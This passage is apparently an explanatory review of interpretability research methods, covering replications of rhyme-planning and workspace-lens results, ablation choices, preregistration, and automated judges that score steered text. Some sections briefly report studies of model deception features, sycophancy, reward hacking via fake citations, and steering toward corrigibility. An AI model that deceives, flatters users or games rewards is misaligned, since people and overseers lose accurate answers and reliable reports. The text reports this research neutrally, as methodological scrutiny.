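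The graph of effect against position had a single spike, like Anthropic's, but in six set-ups the spike was at the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. The intervention had no effect at any newline. At the spike, the probability of the injected word rose from about one in a million to 0.85 in Llama, and from an even lower value to 0.48 in Gemma. In the five Qwen set-ups, the probability never rose above 0.01. In one of them it reached 157 times its baseline, but the baseline was so low that the word would still almost never appear.

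Random features also had their largest effect on their own words at the last token, though the effect was far smaller. The spike therefore occurs where any injection has the most effect, and its position isn't evidence about where the model chooses its rhyme. Jacopin also checked every feature active at the newline and found that no more of them pointed to the coming rhyme than features at mid-line tokens did.

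These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a version closer to Anthropic's, in which the prompt ended at the newline and the model wrote the whole last line. When he injected "around" at the newline in Gemma, 703 of 720 lines began with that word. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

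The rhyme did seem to shift a little. With the injection, 38 of the 720 lines ended in "around" or a word that rhymes with it, compared with 21 without the injection (p = 0.03). Excluding lines that ended in "around" itself, the counts were 23 and 17, which is not a significant difference.

Jacopin also counted only lines that don't contain "around", found the rhyme in 0 lines with the injection and 17 without it, and concluded that the injection removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself. The count doesn't support that conclusion, because only 17 of the lines with the injection lack the word, and at the normal rate of about 2.4%, fewer than one of them would be expected to have the rhyme anyway. The failure to redirect the rhyme doesn't depend on this count. The smallest shift the experiment could detect was between 1.3% and 6.1% of lines, depending on the set-up, which is far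 below Anthropic's 70%.

A last experiment did not depend on finding the right features. Jacopin gave Gemma pairs of poems that differ only in the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. He copied the activations at the newline from one poem into the other, at every layer. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch (p = 0.12). Gemma kept to the expected rhyme in about 28% of unpatched lines, so a patch that transferred the whole plan could have changed far more than 11 lines.

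This is the best evidence against a plan at the newline in Gemma, but it has two gaps. The model can still attend to the last word of the third line, so it could recover the original rhyme even if the newline held a plan. Also, the rhyme was expected to stay the same in every control, so none of them showed that the patch can redirect a rhyme when a plan exists.

### Settings the original left out

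Anthropic's paper gives no baseline probabilities or steering strengths, so Jacopin had to try eight strengths from 0.5 to 100. The best was 25 in Gemma and Llama, but 5 in one Qwen set-up and 1 in another, where stronger steering reduced the effect. A replication using a single guessed value could have badly understated the effect.

The choice of feature mattered even more. In one Qwen set-up, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. The probability of the injected word was still only 0.009, so a ratio can mislead when it is reported without its baseline.

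Errors in the code can also produce a false success. In an earlier paper, Jacopin described similar graphs as a replication of Anthropic's result and reported that rhyme features were active at the last token. But the code was reading the activations at the wrong point in the layer. At the right point, those features were completely inactive, with activations of exactly zero. The steering results did not reveal the mistake. Jacopin found it only when he checked which input allowed the transcoder to reconstruct the layer's output.

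Jacopin rightly calls his result a boundary condition and not a refutation. He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of his models. He also cites Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and found that it grows stronger between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The largest of those models would be a good positive control for the patching experiment. If patching the newline redirects the rhyme in that model, the null result in Gemma becomes much more convincing.

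### Nanda's replication of the workspace paper

Rhymes also proved difficult in a replication on a larger model. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the chance that the model produces each token later, averaged over many texts. This gives a direction for each token. The paper claims that the model uses these directions as a working memory for steps it doesn't write down. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne would hold "France" there before answering "Paris".

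Anthropic gave outside experts a draft and invited them to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) collects their responses. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, included a replication on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B in his part. He and two junior researchers built the lens from 25 short texts, whereas Anthropic had used 1,000.

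| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swap a concept and see whether the model's report changes | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Tell the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Look for a distinct band of middle layers | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Read and swap concepts in several languages | Replicated |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
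| Swap the middle step in a chain of facts | Ambiguous |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The most important result is ambiguous. In Claude, replacing "France" in the middle layers changed the answer much more effectively than replacing "Paris" did, which suggests that the model uses "France" as an intermediate step. In Qwen, replacing the answer always worked better. The directions for a country and its capital may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other, in which case the experiment doesn't show an intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to need an intermediate step.

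Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, but his results seem more mixed. In the same commentary, he names the interventions on chains of facts, poetry and arithmetic among the most convincing evidence in Anthropic's paper, and those are the experiments that failed or gave ambiguous results in Qwen. The successful experiments show that the lens can pick out relevant concepts in another company's model, and that swapping them across languages changes the output. They are weaker evidence that Qwen uses these concepts as steps in its reasoning.

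He also treats the low scores and the failures differently. He counts the word associations as a success despite their low scores, because his test allowed only one correct answer and the relevant words ranked high when he read through examples. He attributes the failures in poetry and arithmetic to a possible mistake of his own or to a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but he arrived at them after seeing the results. A pass mark set in advance would have made the successes more convincing, and a positive control would have shown whether the failures came from Qwen or from the code.

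### Zero and mean ablation

Two methods can also give conflicting results for the same model. In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a sparse autoencoder at layer 12 contained a feature that responds when a word occurs for the second time. To find which attention head in that layer drives the feature, the experimenter removed (ablated) the heads one at a time.

Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, cut the feature's activity by 57% when applied to head 3, far more than for the next head reported. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over the test prompts, raised the activity by 7% when applied to the same head. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise for head 2, whose output could be set to zero with almost no effect. Head 3 therefore appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head does under mean ablation.

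The reason is that the two methods remove different things. The output of a head on prompt x has a constant part and a part that varies:

output(x) = m + d(x)

Here m is the average over the test prompts, so d averages zero. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only d. Suppose a head adds 2.9 to a feature on one prompt and 3.1 on another. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the feature by 3 on average. Replacing it with the average makes the head add 3 on both prompts, so the feature's average doesn't change.

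If features responded in proportion to their input, mean ablation would not change their average activity, whatever the head did. Small changes such as the 7% arise because a feature is active only above a threshold and because other parts of the layer also process the head's output.

Researchers often prefer mean ablation because a head's output is never exactly zero in training, so setting it to zero may affect later steps unpredictably. That is a good reason to doubt the 57%. But the result under mean ablation doesn't rule out a role for head 3, because every test prompt contained a repeated word. If head 3 signals repetition, that signal is part of its average on these prompts, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Averaging over similar prompts without a repetition would remove the signal and give a fairer test.

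### Deception features and reports of experience

The same care applies when one study changes a model's activations and another only reads them. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked whether models are playing a role when they claim to be conscious. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. While it replied, they steered it with sparse-autoencoder features whose labels mention deception or roleplay.

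When Berg and colleagues suppressed features linked to roleplay, the model said that it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials. When they amplified the features, it said so in 16%. If the model were roleplaying when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying the features should have made the claims more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role when it denies having experiences.

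That depends on whether the features do what their labels imply. As a check, the researchers applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. These scores fit the labels, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether suppression made the model more honest or amplification made it worse at answering.

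Steering could also make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. The model never claimed experience after prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, whichever way the researchers steered, which is some evidence against this. But if the model strongly favoured "no" after those prompts, steering could have made "yes" more likely without changing the answer. The same could be true of the factual questions in the concept-injection studies. Measuring the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would be a better test.

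*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) asked seven models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families about 50 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?". It then applied classifiers to the models' activations to estimate whether each model treated its own answers as true.

Kaiser and Enderby trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some training examples, they told the model to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", so that a classifier had to learn which answer was true, not just which one the model was about to give. The best classifier was almost perfect on new questions of this kind. Two others were less accurate and tended to follow the forced answer, so Kaiser and Enderby give them less weight.

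In Qwen3-32B, the average probability of "yes" was 0.98 for questions about human experience and 0.16 for questions about the model's own experience. The best classifier gave 0.98 and 0.09 for the same two sets of questions. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar, with 0.23 and 0.21 for the model's own experience. Kaiser and Enderby conclude that the models deny being sentient and that there is no clear evidence that these denials are untruthful.

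The second study is not a failed replication of the first, despite their apparently conflicting results, because Kaiser and Enderby didn't use the prompt about focusing on focus. Without that prompt, Berg's team got no claims of experience from Llama either, even with the deception features suppressed, so the denials are what you would expect from the first study's results. The closest models in the two studies also differ, with Llama 3.3 in one and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 in the other.

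More importantly, both results can be correct, because steering shows how a model answers after its activations are changed, while a classifier estimates whether an ordinary answer agrees with what the model represents as true. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the supposed deception features may track compliance with post-training, so that suppressing them gives the model a new belief rather than exposing a hidden one.

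Their result does not change the figures of 96% and 16%. It is evidence against the idea that the denials are roleplay, because a truth classifier should have labelled roleplayed denials as false. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, because the classifier was trained on uncontroversial facts, nobody has an answer key for questions about a model's experience, and a model can be truthful but mistaken about itself.

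Kaiser and Enderby plan to repeat their test after the self-referential prompt. Suppressing the deception features in the same runs would make the comparison more direct. If the model then output "yes" while the classifier still gave "no", the steering would be changing the answer without changing what the model represents as true. If the classifier gave "yes" before any steering, while the model still output a denial of being conscious, that would support Berg and colleagues. If the classifier switched to "yes" only under steering, the steering might have created the belief, or it might have disturbed the direction that the classifier reads. Running the classifier on ordinary facts under the same steering would help distinguish these two explanations.

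## Preregistered studies and what became of their predictions

Nanda decided which of his Qwen results counted as successes after he had seen them, and Jacopin tried eight steering strengths because Anthropic had published none. Both reported what they did, but choices like these give a researcher many chances to find a positive result. Preregistration limits those chances by requiring the researcher to record the hypotheses, the analysis and the criteria for success in a dated document before seeing the data, and then to report every departure from it.

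Clinical researchers adopted preregistration first, and psychologists followed after many of their findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on language models need it even more. Recruiting people takes time and money, which limits how many versions of a study a psychologist can try. Another run on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can vary the model, prompt, sampling settings and scoring. Interpretability researchers can also vary the layer, steering strength and method.

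### How the chance of a false positive grows

Suppose a steering vector has no effect on a behaviour, and a team tests it at 10 layers and 5 strengths, with 4 prompts and 2 metrics. That makes 400 combinations, and at the usual 5% threshold about 20 of them will pass by luck. If k tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^k

At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for 5 independent tests, 64% for 20, and practically 100% for 400. Real combinations overlap, but even if the 400 are equivalent to only 40 independent tests, the chance is 87%.

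The team could divide the threshold by 400, which would keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or below but miss many real effects. Readers can't make this correction themselves if the paper reports only the combination with the best result. A team that names one combination in advance can test it at the full 5%.

Testing more models can give little protection against false positives if the team chooses which ones to report after seeing the results. If the team fixes three models in advance and requires the vector to pass in all of them at the same combination, the chance of a false positive somewhere among 400 independent combinations is about 5%. If it tests six models and reports any three that worked, the chance is 59%.

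Vaccaro shows how much such choices matter with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

The circuits researchers find also depend on their analytic choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. The search tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 yielded a circuit. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement about its size and location in the model. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers,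 and the second most common in late layers.

Much of that disagreement is about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by location, the statements differed 27% of the time. That is a fairer measure of disagreement about location, and it is still high for analysts who share a model, a task and a toolkit.

### Sign errors in five models

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied sign errors in long calculations, where a language model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, but does the rest correctly. They asked which layers write the sign and whether changing the activations there changes it. The tasks were determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts.

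They used 1,000 cases to choose layers, find a direction for the minus sign and set pass marks, and kept 2,253 for the test. For each of five models, they then committed a plan to git, which records successive versions of files. The plan had six predictions, nearly all with numeric pass marks, and the same commit included the test cases and the chosen layers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that a claim that misses such a mark has failed, and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

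| Prediction | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1: the model settles on the sign in late layers | Phi, Llama, Qwen | Gemma, Mistral |
| P2: the chosen layers push towards the sign the model writes | Mistral, Phi, Llama, Qwen | Gemma |
| P3: one direction separates minus from plus (for Phi, removing it at one chosen layer has more effect than at control layers) | Mistral, Phi, Llama | Gemma, Qwen |
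| P4: removing the direction weakens the wrong sign (for Phi, it barely does) | Mistral, Phi, Llama, Qwen | Gemma |
| P5: the sign signal affects correct answers as registered (for Phi, removing it changes few wrong ones) | Mistral, Phi, Llama, Qwen | Gemma had no bar |
| P6: steering flips wrong signs and a random direction doesn't (for Phi, steering flips at most 10%) | All five | None |

Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed, five missed narrowly and one missed clearly.

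The most informative result is for Phi-4, whose signs settled in late layers more consistently than any other model's. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless predicted that steering there would fail. Steering flipped 6 of 145 wrong signs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, so the 10% bar also works as an equivalence test. In the other four models, steering flipped between 24% and 58% of the registered cases, so they serve as positive controls.

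The null result applies only to the steering strengths in the plan, which went up to 3. In exploratory runs at strength 12, steering a single layer flipped 29 of 40 integration errors in Phi. The prediction was also probably safer than it sounds, because the researchers had set their thresholds using other cases from the same model and may already have seen that steering had little effect on Phi. If so, the test shows that the pattern holds for new problems, but not that the researchers predicted it from theory.

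The total of 23 combines tests that differ from model to model. Mistral passed P5 because steering broke at least 40% of its correct answers, while Llama passed a different P5 test because patching broke no more than 5%. The total also includes Llama's P6 test, which the researchers added after the freeze and labelled exploratory. On P1, Phi and Mistral both passed for determinants and narrowly missed for integration, but this counted as a confirmation only under Phi's plan. Dropping the exploratory test and scoring Phi's P1 result by Mistral's rule gives 21 of 28.

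Four predictions for Gemma narrowly failed. The registered plan specified layers 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 had the strongest influence in the test data. Agarwal and colleagues still scored the layers in the plan. Their main text, however, describes 58 and 60 as the layers chosen in advance from the earlier data. This contradicts their appendix, and readers could not have noticed it without the registration.

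The plans are in a public repository. Their git dates run from 31 August to 15 September 2026, but a git date comes from the committer's own computer, so it is weaker evidence than an outside time stamp. The researchers say they edited only one plan after freezing it, withdrawing Gemma's P5 bar the same day and before any measurement. They say later plans drew on lessons from earlier models, so the five plans aren't independent forecasts. The record doesn't change the main conclusion about Phi, but it weakens the case that Gemma replicates the pattern.

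### SteerCheck's frozen tests

Luo and colleagues also preregistered *SteerCheck*, in which their vector for reducing sycophancy failed its test against three families of control vectors. The first family consists of random directions, and the second of random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. For the third, the researchers rebuilt the vector from its original pairs of examples, but chose at random which example in each pair to subtract from the other. They scaled every vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, which is a fairer match than equal length.

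Before the confirmatory run, the researchers fixed the families of comparison vectors, the number of vectors, the statistics and the threshold. The sycophancy vector had a larger average effect than all 320 vectors in each of the first two families. Four of the 320 coin-toss vectors had a larger average effect than the sycophancy vector. This gave a corrected p-value of 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01, so the sycophancy vector failed the coin-toss test.

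Luo and colleagues later reconstructed the control vectors and found that many coin-toss vectors closely resembled the original. The differences between examples largely share one direction, so adding them with random signs often gives a vector near that direction or its opposite. A quarter of the coin-toss vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and the four that outperformed it were near-copies, with similarities between 0.80 and 0.93.

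They kept the negative verdict and labelled the new analysis post hoc, which seems right. The vector still failed the test they had set, but that failure is poor evidence that its content doesn't matter.

In another part of the project, the preregistration changed a conclusion. Luo and colleagues examined three layers in each of three models and found the same general pattern in all nine cases. They had also registered certain results in Qwen2.5 as anchors, which had to recur on an independent set of prompts. The anchors failed, and the researchers withdrew their claim about the causal path behind the effect, even though the nine matching cases could easily have been taken for a successful replication.

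The vector also transferred poorly to new data. On 1,024 fresh factual claims, it changed answer scores as predicted in one of three models and didn't pass the accuracy test in any of them. The team had registered the third model, Gemma, after seeing partial results for the other two.

For free-text answers, the plan required checking the automated judge, Gemma-3-27B, against human raters. Three raters labelled 1,368 responses and agreed almost every time. To pass, the judge had to reach a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 against their labels. An F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it assigns a label with the share of responses deserving that label that it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores, counting rare labels as much as common ones. The judge scored 0.562 overall and zero on one of the main labels.

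Luo and colleagues therefore treated the judge's 246,528 sets of labels as descriptive and based their confirmatory tests on the human ratings. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of factually correct replies by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which passed, and by 2 in Qwen3-14B, which did not. The check provides little evidence of how the judge would handle incoherent text, because all but one of the 1,368 responses were coherent.

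The first version of the analysis program also departed from the plan in two ways. For three tests, it pooled prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, and it left out a registered accuracy measure. The team corrected both errors after seeing the outputs, without changing any thresholds or data, and kept the original reports. An outsider can't rule out that disappointing results prompted the search for errors, but can check the corrected analysis against the plan.

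To protect the record, the team stored hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone edits the file. A hash can show that a plan is unchanged, but not when its author wrote it. The archive belongs to the team, which discloses that reading a file invalidated one of the archive's access-time seals.

### Failed predictions and late amendments

Some preregistered studies got predictions wrong. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies why merged models collapse, preregistered fourteen predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the opposite of what it predicted about sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma. Failures like these are some evidence that the predictions were really registered in advance, because nobody would gain much by backdating a wrong prediction.

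Mahale drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and tagged the plan in the repository before the main run. One prediction was that the circuits would be as stable as random ones of the same size. The planned pooled comparison made the real circuits look less stable, but with size held fixed they were more stable. Statements about real circuits disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random ones. The study reports the prediction as rejected and explains why the pooled result is misleading. It still concludes that these circuits are too unstable to serve as regulatory evidence.

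Besides passes and failures, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate category for predictions it could not score because a measurement or intervention failed its validity check. This keeps a broken experiment from counting as a null result.

Amendments are easiest to judge when the authors state what they knew when they made them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) does this for every amendment. Its plan included interpretations for a rise of at least 5 percentage points and for a change of less than 5, but not for a fall of 5 or more. By the time the authors noticed this gap, a fall looked like the most likely result. The study acknowledges that one way of filling the gap would have left no outcome that could count against the claim.

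Other records vary in how much an outsider can check. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that predict fluid motion, used code that opened the test data only if the plan was committed and unmodified. The first plan was amended seven minutes later, after two short trial runs. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the time of one freeze to the second, but outsiders can't confirm it because the repository is private.

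### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before data collection. If they accept it, the journal or conference agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan or disclose any departures from it. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that null results are then as likely to be published as positive ones, and that reviewers can correct a bad design before anyone runs the experiment. For example, a reviewer could have calculated that no vector would pass the first version of SteerCheck. The reviewers also hold a copy of the plan, which settles most doubts about when it was written.

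Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* describes a 2020 pilot in which researchers submitted papers without results. The papers in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* cover subjects such as 3D point clouds and the choice of training examples. The conference held another workshop in 2021. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) notes that these workshops used the word "pre-registration" for what other fields call registered reports. In 2021, *Preregistering NLP Research* reported that no journal in language processing was known to offer the format.

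The interpretability studies described above relied on records that their authors kept, probably in part because the work moved quickly. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the paper 12 August, and few reviewers could assess a plan in that time. In other sciences, there is clearer evidence that registered reports reduce bias than that unreviewed plans do, partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so.

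### Objections to preregistration

In much interpretability work, researchers look inside a model without knowing what they will find, and a binding plan could discourage this. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. Agarwal and colleagues explored one set of cases and tested on another, and the most useful finding in SteerCheck came from an unplanned analysis. Vaccaro's reply is convincing, but it means many published mechanistic claims remain exploratory until someone tests them on new data.

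Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that preregistration achieves little for simulated economic experiments because anyone can rerun one for a dollar. Others add that publishing the code is enough of a safeguard. Vaccaro answers that cheap reruns make a hidden search easier, and that the final code doesn't show the versions the authors abandoned. For open models, an independent test of the reported setting on fresh data would remove the benefit of the original search, however large it was. But somebody has to run that test, whereas the original authors can write a plan with little effort.

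A private commit is weak evidence by itself that a prediction came before the experiment. Its author can set the date, or run the experiment first and register the version that worked. Third-party registries such as OSF prevent false dates, but they can't prevent researchers from running the experiment before registering. Vaccaro therefore asks authors to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, but concedes that dishonest researchers can lie. A public prediction about an unreleased model would be stronger evidence, since nobody outside the company developing it could have run the test.

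Pilot results also influence predictions, even when they are reported honestly. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) fixed its predictions when published values were already available for one of its models. The paper disclosed this, so readers can give that model less weight than the five models that came later.

Preregistering a bad test doesn't make it a better one. If a plan compares the best of many vectors with a single random vector, rather than with a null that uses the same search, the comparison is unfair even when it is registered in advance. In *What Survives Control Calibration?*, Uyar fixed in advance a strict rule for deciding whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. No candidate passed in GPT-2 small or in a miniature transformer. But the correct description also failed in an artificial system built around a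 known algorithm, because it only tied with the controls, so the GPT-2 result is hard to interpret. A plan can guard against this problem by requiring a positive control to pass before anyone opens the test data.

A single registered combination of model, prompt and settings may be an arbitrary choice among thousands, and a clean test of it gives no evidence about the others. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of combinations, together with the rule for combining their results. Mahale did this for circuits, and the differences in results between settings became the main finding.

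## How automated judges turn broken text into positive results

A preregistered plan can fix the prompts, the layers and the pass mark, but the result still depends on the judge. SteerCheck's human raters saw almost no incoherent replies, so their labels couldn't show how its judge handles text that steering has made incoherent. When a judge makes mistakes on such text, they often make the claim being tested look better supported than it is.

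### Why damage can look like success

A steering vector changes the logits of the possible next tokens. Suppose that "owl" has a probability of 0.01% at some point in a reply, and that the vector adds 1 to its logit for each unit of strength. Adding x to a logit multiplies the token's odds by e^x, so the probability of "owl" rises to about 1.5% at strength 5 and 69% at strength 10, where two words in three would be "owl". Real models respond less regularly, because later layers transform the vector and the text so far also affects the next word. But the same change that brings the concept into the reply can also displace words that a sentence needs.

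*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested vectors that make a model explain things by analogy. At moderate strengths, a reply contained one to three markers such as "imagine" or "similar to", up from none. When one of the vectors was too strong, Gemma's count of "imagine" rose from at most 2 to 37–40, while the quality scores fell to 1.0–1.4 on a 1–5 scale. A judge that only checks whether the text uses the language of analogy could easily count these replies as successes.

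Judges can also score a mostly broken reply as positive because a fragment of it fits. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change it. One prompt asked whether the model would mind a change that made it write in the style of a particular book. At strength 2, the reply was enthusiastic and fluent. At strength 10, it began by agreeing to try, then repeated "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge still counted this as corrigible, which is defensible because the opening does express consent. But the reply is poor evidence that the vector controls corrigibility, because a model that can barely form sentences is not processing the request normally. For this reason, the study scores fluency separately and filters on it.

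Some rubrics have no suitable category for broken text. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring hallucination from 1 to 5, where 1 means entirely factual and 5 means mostly inaccurate or fabricated. A string of repeated words fits neither description, but the judge still has to choose a number. If it gives such strings a 4 or 5, a vector that merely breaks the text will look like a hallucination vector. A separate coherence check could catch this error.

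### A dose-response curve without an effect

Suppose a vector has no effect on the behaviour being tested, but breaks more replies as its strength rises. Also suppose the judge makes no mistakes on coherent text but passes 30% of broken replies.

| Steering strength | Broken replies | Measured success rate | True success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 20% | 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% | 0% |
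| High | 60% | 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% | 0% |

With 100 replies at each strength, the difference between 0% and 18% has a p-value below 0.00001, and even the difference between 0% and 6% is significant (p = 0.03). Researchers often treat a response that grows with the dose as good evidence of causation, and the vector does cause the rise here, but only by damaging the text.

Unsteered control runs can't reveal the problem because none of their replies are broken. If the judge passes 0 of 100 control replies, its false-positive rate on coherent text is probably below 3%. Its rate on broken text could still be 30%, and 10,000 more control replies wouldn't help measure it.

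Steering with a random vector is a better control if it breaks as many replies as the concept vector does. It can still understate the error, because the fragments it produces won't contain the concept's words. A stricter control would take broken replies from an unrelated vector and insert the concept's words as often as they appear in the real experiment. These replies contain the concept's words only because they were inserted, so the share the judge passes estimates its false-positive rate on this kind of text.

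Plotting the damage from steering beside its success also helps. In *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, Gemma 3 models had to say what kind of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while a steering vector pushed them towards "owl". The post plots the share of replies that contain "owl" against the loss of accuracy on five simple coding questions. Steering counts as usable only where the model gives the wrong bird and can still write code. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so they had no usable range. A count of "owl" alone might have suggested that they only needed stronger steering. Five coding questions are a coarse measure, though, since each one changes the score by 20 percentage points.

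### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a researcher knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the measured rate can be corrected. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. If π is the true success rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

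Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if the two error rates apply to the replies being corrected. In the invented experiment, the judge's specificity is 1.00 at low strength, 0.94 at medium and 0.82 at high, because the share of broken replies changes. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the corrected rates depend heavily on which specificity is used.

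| Specificity used in the correction | Low strength | Medium strength | High strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 throughout, from unsteered replies | 0% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.92 throughout, the average over strengths | −9.8% | −2.4% | 12.2% |
| The value measured at each strength | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Using the specificity from unsteered replies makes the false effect slightly larger. Using the average is no better, because it lowers the whole curve and makes it steeper.

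Sensitivity can change with strength too. Suppose the true rate is 40% at two strengths, but the judge detects 90% of the successes at the lower strength and only 50% at the higher one, where the text is harder to follow. With no false positives, the measured rates are 36% and 20%. A researcher who divides both by 90% to correct for missed successes will conclude that the effect fades from 40% to 22%.

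People therefore have to label a sample of replies in every arm of the experiment, including the controls. Small samples leave a wide margin of error. If the researcher scores 100 replies at high strength and estimates specificity from 50 human-labelled failures, the corrected rate of 0% has a 95% interval of about ±18 percentage points. With 1,000 replies and 500 labelled failures, the interval shrinks to about ±6 points. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the judge is close to guessing and the correction is useless.

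The raters also need a rule for scoring broken text, and the right rule depends on the claim. A reply that repeats "owl" forty times is a success if the claim is that a vector makes the word more likely, but not if the claim is that the model now takes a caracara to be an owl.

### What 90% precision leaves out

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, gave their judge a "degenerate" category for broken text. They studied which sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B-IT represent the Assistant and which represent characters that the model plays or writes about. For each feature, the judge (Qwen-3.7 Max) read 72 steered replies and 36 unsteered ones and described the main effect of steering. It then marked each steered reply as showing the effect, as degenerate, or as neither.

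A human annotator labelled 191 of the steered replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Measured against these labels, the judge had a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.92. A second annotator agreed with the first on 93% of the replies, so the judge did about as well as another person would.

Recall is the same as sensitivity, but precision differs from specificity. A precision of 0.90 means that 10% of the replies the judge passed did not show the effect. The correction requires the share of replies without the effect that the judge passed, which we can calculate from the other figures. If a share π of all replies truly shows the effect, a recall of 0.98 means that the judge correctly passes 0.98π and misses 0.02π. The correct passes are 90% of all passes, so the false ones are 0.98π/9, or about 0.109π. The errors total about 0.129π. An accuracy of 0.92 means that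 errors are 8% of all replies, so π is about 0.62 and false passes are about 6.8% of all replies. The judge therefore passes about 18% of the replies that lack the effect, which make up 38% of the total, and its specificity is about 0.82. Rounding in the published figures allows anything from roughly 0.74 to 0.87.

With that specificity, a feature that did nothing would seem to show an effect in about 18% of replies. The judge's precision for that feature would be zero, since every pass would be wrong. Precision depends on how common real effects are, so precision measured on features that mostly work doesn't apply to a control arm.

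The audit also provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy on broken text. For each feature, it included at most two replies that the judge had marked as degenerate, and it combined them with the replies marked as neither. Fewer than 20% of all the replies were degenerate, so even a high error rate on them would have changed the overall figures only moderately.

To guard against stray errors, Danilov and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 10 of 12 replies showed the effect in at least two of six groups. If each reply had an independent 18% chance of being wrongly passed by the judge, the chance of 10 or more false passes in a given group would be below two in a million. But when the researchers steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 met the requirement.

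Independent errors can't explain this. The random directions may have changed the text in a consistent way, as Danilov and colleagues believe almost any large enough push will. Or the judge may have made the same mistake across a whole group of replies. The rubric makes this explanation plausible, because under it a feature does "ONE coherent thing" and the judge must find that effect before scoring the replies. A judge that misreads the effect will then check all 72 replies for the wrong one. The rubric also puts precision first and excludes weak changes, which should limit the problem.

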